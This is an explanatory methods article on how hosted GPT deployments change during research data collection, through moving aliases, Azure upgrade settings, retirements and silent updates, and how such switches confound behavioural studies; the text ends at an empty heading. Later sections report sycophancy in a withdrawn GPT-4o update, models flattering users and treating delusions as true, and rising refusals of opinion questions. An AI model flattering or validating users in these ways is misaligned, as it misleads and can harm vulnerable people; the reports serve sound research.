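# Changing hosted GPT deployments during a study: effects on behavioural comparisons and how to handle them

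## What is a model deployment, and why does it matter if it changes during a study?

A model deployment is the named endpoint that a program calls to use a language model on another company's computers, together with the model, settings, filters and hardware behind it. Researchers in psychology, education, software engineering and other fields now collect data from such deployments, often using the GPT models that OpenAI develops and that both OpenAI and Microsoft sell access to. The provider can change what is behind an endpoint while the endpoint's name and the researcher's code stay the same.

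Suppose a team wants to know whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shares money more generously when the prompt describes the other player as poor. The team runs a neutral prompt in February 2026 and the "poor" prompt in April, using the same deployment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In March, the deployment switches to GPT-5.1. The code runs as before, and the April answers are more generous. The team can't tell whether the description or the new model caused the difference.

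The dates in this example are realistic. Microsoft retired two releases of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and automatically upgraded Standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers could not always tell whether their deployments would be upgraded. In February, Shah (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum, in *Azure OpenAI gpt40 auto-upgrade and retirement*, whether a different type of GPT-4o deployment would also be upgraded in March. The reply explained the general upgrade policy but did not confirm the month.

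### Names for models and deployments

Everyday labels are too imprecise for this problem. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) points out that "ChatGPT" can mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, each of which has several dated versions. The terms below are narrower.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A generation of models | GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
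| Snapshot | One dated, fixed release of a model | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
| Alias | A general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot | gpt-4o |
| Variant | A size or capability tier within a family | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano |
| Region | The location of the data centres that process a request | swedencentral |
| Deployment type | The hosting option that fixes where requests go and whether capacity is shared or reserved | Global Standard |
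| Switch | Any change of snapshot, variant, region or deployment type during data collection, whoever caused it | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to gpt-5.1 |

Microsoft says "version" where OpenAI says "snapshot". A snapshot lets users "lock in a specific version of the model", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, but an alias can be moved to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company released the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and pointed it to a newer model on 16 March, so a two-week study that used this alias could have sampled two models.

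You cannot always tell from a name which kind it is. "gpt-4o" is both a family name and an alias. On Azure, it is a model name that the customer combines with a separate version number, and Microsoft gives the example of a gpt-4o deployment that starts on version 2024-08-06 and moves automatically to 2024-11-20. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, with no date in its name. Variant names have also become less clear. "Mini" and "nano" suggest a smaller model, but the GPT-5.6 variants are called Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI routes the plain name gpt-5.6 to Sol.

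Deployment types exist mainly on Azure. Microsoft may process requests to a "global" deployment in any Azure region, while other types limit processing to a smaller area the customer chooses. "Provisioned" types reserve capacity for one customer, and standard types charge by use and offer best-effort service.

### What lies between a prompt and an answer

A request passes through several layers, and a provider or a customer can alter each of them separately.

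The main part of a deployment is the snapshot, which consists of the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers may also steer the model by placing a system prompt, which the researcher never sees, before the researcher's own prompt. Feuerriegel and colleagues name these hidden prompts as one reason why the same model can behave differently in a web interface and through the API, the programming interface that code uses. They also name safety layers, memory and the infrastructure that runs the model.

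On Azure, the safety layer includes a content filter, a separate set of models that checks both the prompt and the answer. By default, Microsoft blocks material above a "medium" severity for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but customers can change these settings. A blocked request returns either an error or an answer marked as filtered. The resulting gaps in the dataset are not random, because a study of prejudice or aggression will lose its most extreme answers first. If the threshold changes during the study, the filter will remove a different set of answers, even though the model snapshot is the same.

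Sampling settings control how the service picks words from the model's options. The best known is temperature, which controls randomness; a token limit caps the length of the answer. Changing models can remove a setting. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that GPT-5 no longer lets users set a temperature, so a team that switches to it from GPT-4o loses a setting it may have described in its methods section.

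The last part of a deployment is the hardware and the software that runs the model on it. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reworked this software and that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster with unchanged weights. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in the component that converts images into input for GPT-5.4 and told users that some image tasks might improve. The speed change may not have affected any answers, but the image fix plausibly did in studies that used pictures. The model name stayed the same after the fix.

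### A model as a distribution over answers

Ask a GPT model the same question twice and the answers may differ. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, therefore describe a model as a probability distribution over all possible answers, from which each actual answer is one random draw. In symbols, the distribution is

$$P(y \mid x, s, h, \theta)$$

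where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the prompt, $s$ the snapshot, $h$ any hidden instructions and $\theta$ the settings. For a hosted service the filter and the hardware belong on the right-hand side as well.

The model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the tokens so far; the service draws one, appends it and repeats the step. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log probability, or logprob, and some services return it with the answer. Suppose the next token can only be "yes", with probability 0.8, or "no", with probability 0.2. The logprobs (in natural logarithms) are then about −0.22 and −1.61. Temperature $T$ changes the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At $T = 1$ they stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "yes" rises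 to 0.94, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.67. As $T$ approaches zero, the service should pick the most likely token every time, but Feuerriegel and colleagues note that outputs can still vary at temperature zero because of the hardware. This variation is called nondeterminism.

A single answer is therefore weak evidence about a model, and a study has to estimate some property of the distribution of answers, such as the share of "yes" answers, the average amount given away, or the expected score on a test. Tschisgale and Wulff sent one physics question to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at temperature 1, ten times every three hours for almost three months, and scored each answer between 0 and 1. The 6,930 scores averaged 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.260. If the draws are independent, even an average of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.08.

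Researchers normally reduce this noise by collecting more answers, which works by the law of large numbers as long as every answer comes from the same distribution. A model switch breaks that condition. If the old model picks option A 70% of the time and the new one 50%, a team that collects 600 answers before the switch and 400 after it will get a pooled share of about 62%. That figure describes neither model, and it depends on the date of the switch. Doubling the sample in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around 62%. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that whenever a distribution shifts during sampling, the average depends on the sampling window and does not estimate a single stable quantity.

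### Subject, tool and partner

How a deployment change affects a study depends on the model's role. The model can be the subject under test, a tool that codes or scores data, or a partner that human participants talk to.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes two uses of models as research subjects. Some researchers study the behaviour of AI systems in its own right, while others use a model in place of people and must then provide evidence that its answers match human ones. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), a virtual subject's answers should fit the attitudes and background of the person it simulates and reproduce the patterns found in comparable human data. If the model is switched during a study of AI behaviour, the data collected after the switch concern a different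 system. In a study of simulated people, there is the added problem that any evidence of a match with humans came from the old snapshot, and nobody has yet checked the new one.

When a model is used as a tool, it does work that a human coder or grader used to do, such as sorting interview passages into categories or rating essays. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of work in human–computer interaction, asks authors to make sure that such tools remain "standardized and accurate". Switching models during a study changes the standard applied to the interviews or essays. If the model used in April is stricter than the earlier one, April's essays will look worse than they would have under the earlier model.

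The partner role is the newest of these, and changes to it are probably the hardest to repair. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents one example of software that puts live conversations with a model into online experiments. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants in every condition practised on models that played a role, and those in two of the conditions also talked to an AI coach. If the role-playing model changed halfway through a study like this, with all conditions running side by side, the practice would change in every condition. If the coach model changed, the treatment would change only in the conditions that had a coach, and later participants in those conditions would receive a different intervention under the same label.

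What a team can redo also depends on the model's role. It can run stored essays through a single model again, and it can repeat prompts to a model subject while the old deployment is still available. But a person who has already had a conversation with the old model partner cannot have it for the first time with the new one.

A study can use one endpoint for several tasks, such as chatting with participants and later rating the transcripts. If the model behind that endpoint changes during the study, the treatment and the measurement both change.

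### Confounding and instrumentation

A confound is a factor that varies with the condition under study and also affects the outcome. In the February and April example, the model is a perfect confound because every neutral prompt went to GPT-4o and every "poor" prompt went to GPT-5.1. If the team had run both prompts in each month, the switch would have affected both conditions, and the comparison within each month would have been fair. If model and condition had overlapped only partly, the result could still have been biased, with the amount depending on the overlap.

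Methodologists described this kind of problem long before language models. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley call the most basic requirement of an experiment internal validity, meaning that the treatment really made the difference in that experiment. They list eight classes of outside influence that threaten it. One is instrumentation, a change in the measuring instrument, observers or scorers that changes the results. Their examples include spring scales that stretch with use, observers who grow more skilled or more bored, and graders whose standards shift between the first batch of essays and the second. For the essays, they suggest shuffling both batches together and having them graded by someone who does not know which batch each essay came from.

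A switch in the tool role closely fits this description, although it resembles a change of observers, which Campbell and Stanley also mention, more than a stretching spring. Later definitions are broader. Athabasca University's *Instrumentation* page, a teaching text, includes the instrument that delivers the treatment as well as the one that measures the outcome, so its definition also covers the partner role. White, Maher and Rowan (2022), in *A Framework for addressing Instrumentation Biases when using Observation Systems*, count any change in how an instrument works across conditions, whether between pre-test and post-test or between a control and an intervention group. On that definition, a team can have the problem without any change over time if it runs one condition on a full-size model and the other on a mini.

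The subject role fits less well, because the model is then what is being measured. Selection is a closer match on Campbell and Stanley's list, in which the groups being compared differed from the start. The February and April answers come, in effect, from two different populations.

*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 software engineering studies that had given 69 research tasks to language models. It found that the resulting threats to validity, including dependence on a particular model, were substantially underreported. It also identifies the model version and hidden system prompts as configuration that shapes findings and that papers frequently leave out.

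Random assignment alone does not remove the problem. Campbell and Stanley considered an experiment that randomly assigns students to two groups but then treats each group in a single, separate session. Anything peculiar to either session, such as a disruptive joke or a fire across the street, could then explain the difference between the groups, so they would not call such a study a true experiment. A team that draws lots to decide which prompts to run in February and which in April has the same problem.

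## How do hosted GPT deployments change while data are being collected?

Sometimes the provider or the researcher changes a deployment in the middle of a study. Providers announce some changes months ahead and make others without notice. OpenAI and Microsoft follow different rules, so the same snapshot can stay available longer on one service than on the other.

### Aliases that move

In the simplest case, the provider points an alias to a newer snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Google states in its documentation that the auto-updated alias for its Gemini models "always points to the latest stable model".

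A dated snapshot avoids changes during data collection until the provider retires it. What happens then depends on the service and, on Azure, on a setting that many researchers have probably never checked.

### Azure's upgrade settings

Each Azure deployment has a version and an upgrade setting. Microsoft's *Working with models* gives three possible values for the setting.

| Setting | While the version is still available | When the version retires |
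|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | The deployment moves to each new default version within two weeks of the change of default | It moves to the current default |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | The deployment stays on its version | It moves to the current default |
| NoAutoUpgrade | The deployment stays on its version | It stops working |

Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. A team whose deployment is set to OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable can know the two-week period in which its model will change, but not the exact day. The change may come long before the old version retires. In January 2025, Microsoft began moving auto-updating deployments of GPT-3.5 Turbo from version 1106 to version 0125, although version 1106 was not due to retire before the end of May.

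If the upgrade setting is empty, Azure treats it as OnceCurrentVersionExpired. A deployment on a chosen version then keeps that version until Azure retires it, then switches to another model, whose answers can end up in the dataset. Only NoAutoUpgrade prevents this, by making the deployment fail at retirement.

These settings control Standard, Global Standard and Data Zone Standard deployments. Microsoft does not upgrade provisioned deployments. The customer chooses when to move and must first check that there is capacity for the new model. If the customer does nothing, requests fail once the old model retires. Confusingly, Microsoft's sample output shows a provisioned deployment with the value OnceCurrentVersionExpired, which suggests an automatic upgrade. Customers must also move batch deployments, which process large files of requests, by creating a new deployment and resubmitting the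 jobs.

### Retirement dates and notices

Microsoft's policy is to retire a "generally available" model, meaning one it considers ready for ordinary use, 18 months after launch. From 12 months onwards, only subscriptions that have already deployed that version can use it. Microsoft treats a new subscription as a new customer, even if it belongs to the same organisation. A lab that opens a new Azure subscription halfway through a study, perhaps because it has switched to a different grant, could therefore find that it can't use the model from that subscription.

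Microsoft emails the subscription's administrators at least 60 days before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to act faster if it finds a security or compliance problem. At a university, the administrators may be in the IT department, so a doctoral student who only has a key to the deployment may never see the warning.

The student could instead check the model's status with a script, but the labels are easy to misread. "Deprecated" in the data the script receives means the model is no longer available, whereas in Microsoft's documentation it means existing customers can still use the model.

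Teams may also not know which model will replace the one they are using. Microsoft says that it chooses the official replacement about 90 to 120 days before a model retires. On 6 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 models on Microsoft's schedule that were due to retire over the next eight weeks, only nine of which had a named replacement. Fifteen of the 29 were generally available, so at least six generally available models had no named replacement.

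### Preview models

Microsoft offers preview models as experimental and makes weaker promises about them. It may change a preview model's weights, the software that runs it or the format of requests, so the model can change while its version label stays the same. The initial retirement date is typically 90 days after launch, although Microsoft sometimes extends it. When Microsoft retires a preview, it either moves existing deployments to a replacement or shuts them down. Customers get at least 30 days' notice but cannot choose to keep the preview.

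An upgrade can end a comparison between two models by replacing both with the same one. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed six chat previews, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3, that were all due to retire on 29 June, with gpt-chat-latest as their replacement. If a team had been comparing gpt-5-chat with gpt-5.2-chat and Microsoft had upgraded both deployments, both would have run the same model in July. The replacement was also a preview, due to retire in November.

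### The upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

The retirement of GPT-4o in spring 2026 shows how these rules work. In January, Mamidgi (2026) posted the text of Microsoft's customer notice about the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o (*Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*). Microsoft planned to set GPT-5.1 as the replacement for both snapshots on 9 March, upgrade deployments that had automatic upgrades turned on "during the weeks prior to retirement", and retire the snapshots on 31 March.

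Upgrades to GPT-5.1 could therefore begin on 9 March, but the start date varied between customers because Microsoft schedules automatic upgrades one region after another. The timing is less predictable than the description of OnceCurrentVersionExpired suggests, since that setting is supposed to take effect on the retirement date. A team that planned to finish collecting data on 30 March could have lost its model up to three weeks earlier.

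The upgrade of Standard deployments covered eight regions, seven in the United States and one in Sweden. Two labs running the same protocol, one in Sweden and one in the eastern United States, could have been using different models for part of March. They would have had to test GPT-5.1 beforehand on another deployment type, such as Global Standard, because Microsoft did not offer it as a Standard deployment anywhere before the upgrade.

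The upgrade replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, a different model family, but a deployment that a customer had named "gpt-4o-study" would have kept that name. Microsoft did not move these deployments to the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, although it was still available and deployments already using it did not change in March. A team that had switched to that snapshot manually would have stayed within the GPT-4o family.

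Some teams will have noticed the upgrade because their code broke. GPT-5.1 does not accept max_tokens, an older setting that limits the length of an answer, so scripts that sent it got an error, while other scripts could keep collecting data.

The retirement date also depended on the deployment type. The January notice covered Standard, Global Standard and Data Zone Standard deployments. By 10 February, Microsoft's documentation gave a retirement date of 1 October for types other than Standard, which is why Shah was unsure about a Data Zone Standard deployment. Two teams using the same snapshot in the same region could have had retirement dates six months apart.

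### The October retirements

In June, Microsoft still planned to retire all the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4o mini on 1 October 2026. It appears to have postponed at least some of these retirements. In November, *Model Deprecations and Retirements*, a list from the reseller Core42, gave 14 April 2027 as the date for GPT-4o mini and the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Microsoft had also planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, but *Model deprecation dates*, a list that another company, Synthflow, updated that day, gives the same April date for it.

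Both lists are second-hand, and Synthflow warns that its dates may not apply to customers who use their own Azure accounts, so the postponement is likely but not certain. Neither list establishes what happened in October to the May and August snapshots on Azure's other deployment types. Microsoft tells customers that it does not grant extensions to retirement dates, but it had already moved one GPT-4o date for whole deployment types in early 2026. A team that copied a date into its study plan in June would therefore have needed to check it again by October.

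The replacement for GPT-4o also depends on the service. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 as the replacement in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies, while Core42 replaced one GPT-4o snapshot with another.

| Service | GPT-4o snapshot | Retirement date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, Standard | May and August 2024 | 31 March 2026 | GPT-5.1 |
| Azure, other deployment types | May and August 2024 | 1 October 2026, as planned in June | GPT-5.1 |
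| Azure Government | November 2024 | 1 October 2026, as planned | GPT-4.1 |
| Core42 | August 2024 | 20 January 2026 | GPT-4o, November 2024 |

A methods section that reports only "GPT-4o, later upgraded by the provider" could describe any of these rows.

### OpenAI's API and ChatGPT

OpenAI's own API has no equivalent of Azure's upgrade settings. Researchers choose a version through the model name in their requests, and a dated snapshot stays available until OpenAI retires it, which OpenAI promises to announce in advance. Researchers then have to choose the next model themselves, so they know that the model has changed.

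These shutdowns are frequent. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o among the models to be shut down that day. Four days after the deadline, Batista confirmed in *Fim de uma era* (2026) that OpenAI had shut off old versions of GPT-4 and o1. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, together with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

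OpenAI will then shut off GPT-5.1 on its API on 1 April, as Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026) reports. Under Microsoft's June schedule, the model stays available on Azure until 15 May. A team that uses GPT-4o until January and then switches to GPT-5.1, Azure's chosen replacement, will have 11 weeks on OpenAI's API before it has to change models again.

The two companies also differ in how they treat fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples. OpenAI's October shutdown included fine-tuned versions of the retiring models. Under Microsoft's notice about GPT-4o, existing fine-tuned deployments could run for a year after the base model retired.

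ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, follows a separate timetable from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept it in the API. Conversely, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's plan to end API access to a GPT-4o model in February 2026 did not apply to ChatGPT. Access can also depend on a user's subscription. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. Study participants who use their own ChatGPT accounts may therefore be talking to different models on the same day.

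Researchers can't easily find out which model snapshot a hosted chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used.

### Changes without a new version

Upgrades and retirements leave a public record, even if the researcher misses it, but other changes may not. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in a system or its behaviour that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and a date.

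A provider can change the model itself by training it further or by quantizing it, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save computing power. It can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the hidden system prompt, adjust a safety filter or change the routing rules that decide where each request goes. No provider that Abraham and Bucknall studied reports the route in its API responses.

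Microsoft says that the weights of a generally available model are fixed and that security patches to the software around it do not affect outputs. Outsiders cannot fully check these claims from public documentation, because Azure does not disclose the numerical precision at which it runs a model. Microsoft does not make the same commitment for preview models.

Content filters are a clearer case because the difference between the services is public. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's API lacks the content filter that Azure turns on by default. If a team studying prejudice moves from Azure to OpenAI's API halfway through and keeps the same GPT-5 snapshot, some answers that Azure would have blocked will reach the dataset, and the model will seem to have become more prejudiced.

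### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much providers disclose about changes like these. They drew up 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and applied them to nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also used the public record to answer four further questions about seven hosting services, including Azure and Amazon's Bedrock.

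All nine companies use versioned or dated model names in their APIs. Five document a name that users can pin to a fixed snapshot, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests is the one the company evaluated.

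Even OpenAI, which had the highest total (23 points out of 37), does not specify which snapshot produced the results in its GPT-5 safety report. The report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The model name that an API returns with an answer is the provider's own claim, which users have no public way to confirm.

A host can make changes to a deployment detectable. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes when they change. A researcher can record the hash and check later whether the deployment has changed.

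One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore means little. The finding that no company offers outside verification is more reliable, because the authors searched for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero.

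The scorecard also measures only what companies disclose. A low score is not evidence that a company changed a model in secret, and the totals can't be used to estimate how often silent updates happen.

### Switches that researchers make

Researchers also switch models themselves, often under time pressure. Each Azure deployment has a quota, which limits how much text it can process per minute. One deployment in Microsoft's examples can handle 120,000 tokens a minute and 120 requests every ten seconds. When a script exceeds its limit, requests fail, and researchers may be tempted to add a fallback that sends them to a mini model with spare capacity.

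Switching to the mini model when the token quota runs out lets data collection continue, but it mixes individual answers from two models, so the data can't be divided at a single date. The switch is also unlikely to affect all conditions equally, because longer prompts use up the quota faster. If the treatment prompt is much longer than the control prompt and each condition runs in its own batch, the treatment batch will hit the limit more often and get more of its answers from the mini model.

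An outage can instead lead a team to move to another region. Microsoft does not offer every model version in every region, so the team may have to change version too.

With a provisioned deployment, a researcher can change the model and keep the deployment's name. Microsoft gives the example of switching a deployment called gpt-4o-ptu-deployment from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini. Azure shifts the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes, and answers collected during that time could come from either model. After that, a log that records only the deployment name will still list GPT-4o mini's answers under gpt-4o-ptu-deployment. Microsoft's other method is to create a second deployment, move the traffic to it and delete the original. If the new deployment has a different name, the switch will be visible in the log.

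## How much does behaviour differ between GPT versions and sizes?

Two GPT models can give almost the same results on one task and opposite results on another, so no single figure describes the effect of a switch. In the best-known comparison, also one of the oldest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*). These models are long out of date, but the dispute over what had changed in GPT-4 applies to any upgrade.

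### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The authors chose eight tasks that were fairly easy to score. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
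| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several facts (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code (50 problems) | Ran as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical exam (340 questions) | Correct | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% |

The medical exam and the visual puzzles changed by less than five percentage points, while the other tasks changed by 16 points or more. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed in the opposite direction. For example, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

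GPT-3.5's survey answers show that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. It answered about 95% of the opinion questions in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. Running the same snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% came from the upgrade. Few studies of drift include a repeat test like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several drift studies and finds that none reports how small a change it could have detected.

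### Lost ability or a different default answer?

The prime-number result attracted the most attention. It looked much worse in the paper's first draft (July 2023), in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the draft's test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and the default guess had changed.

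Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. The revised paper breaks down the answers by type, which makes it possible to calculate the accuracy for each type of number:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The column for primes still contains the original figures. The June snapshot got almost every composite right because it labelled nearly every number composite.

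The March snapshot's 70% accuracy on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it almost always answered "prime". The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and at least half of those would be even or end in 5. The March snapshot could find easy factors but probably could not test harder numbers.

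The two teams also disagreed about GPT-4's reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March snapshot wrote out steps, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June snapshot usually gave just "yes" or "no", averaging four. Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March and made almost no difference in June. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They read eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the steps had disappeared, but argued that the March answers had listed possible factors without dividing by them.

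Both sides found that GPT-4 behaved differently, but neither proved what it was able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why ability and behaviour should be distinguished. A model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies rarely repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that companies redo often, shapes how the model responds to a given prompt. A model can therefore keep an ability that an old prompt no longer brings out.

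On the coding task, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as returned fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June snapshot, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June score rose to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%. A study that ran the answers automatically would have recorded a large drop even though the model had become better at programming.

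Most behavioural studies measure how a model responds to a particular prompt, so a change in its default answer can create a false difference between conditions even if its abilities haven't changed. The distinction matters more when a team tries to repair its data, because the team can often fix formatting in stored answers but can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

### Refusals

The share of survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% because the June snapshot refused more often, frequently replying that it had no personal opinions. Some later GPT upgrades have made refusals less common.

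Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers to GPT-4o and later to its successor, GPT-5. Half the prompts were text and half combined text with an image. Human raters scored the harmfulness of each answer and marked outright refusals, without knowing which model had written the answer. GPT-5 refused substantially less often. The figures for harmful answers are harder to use, because one set shows the share of text prompts that led to a harmful answer rising from 4% to 26%, while the paper's summary reports a small fall for text prompts. The two rounds also had different panels of raters, although the statistical model allowed for differences in how strict raters were.

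A smaller upgrade can have a similar effect. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chat models to score the reliability of an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific statement. In two rounds of testing through the API, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and then in 3 of 20. GPT-5.2 Chat never refused in 20 runs, and the average score rose from about 17 to 24.5. The averages leave out refusals, so comparing them misses the drop in refusals and understates the change.

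### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

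OpenAI believes several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

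Both of OpenAI's accounts of the episode, the longer one and the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, discuss only ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o, which had received five major updates since its launch. Studies that called a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API were therefore probably unaffected. However, OpenAI does not say whether the update also reached chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias it offered so that developers could test the model used in ChatGPT.

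A study whose participants used ChatGPT that week could have collected data from the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised system prompt, and then the old model again. For part of 29 April, free and paying participants would have used different versions.

### Agreement with users in GPT-4o and GPT-5

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in longer conversations. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic or psychotic ideas and pseudo-science. Another language model then played the user for 20 turns. They ran each scenario with both models, in the ChatGPT application and through the API, making 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants rated every reply for helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

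In the ChatGPT application, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The two models differed little in helpful behaviour, and GPT-5 still rarely pushed back. Through the API, GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour as it did in the application, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less, so a team using the API would have seen a far larger change from the same upgrade.

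Fourteen conversations per model and interface is a small sample, and the raters' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. The direction was the same when a model did the rating. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same GPT-5 alias twice through the API, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that uses aliases is therefore valid only for the weeks in which the team collected the data.

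### Survey answers and political views

Political questionnaires suggest smaller changes. A team that included researchers at Peking University gave the 62-question Political Compass Test to several versions of ChatGPT. Their paper, *“Turning right”?* (2025), draws on more than 3,000 tests. Euronews (2025) reported that the GPT models kept "libertarian left" values but showed a significant move to the right.

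*Changing Tunes* asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right over time, often when a company released a new version. Their answers changed more on some topics than on others. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) also recorded a step change in GPT-4o's answers when the alias moved to a new snapshot.

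Small average changes like these could still matter if the effect under study is also small. They also need to be compared with how much a single model version varies over time. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that one fixed GPT-4o snapshot went from 30.3% to 14% "yes" answers on a moral dilemma in nine days.

### Length and format

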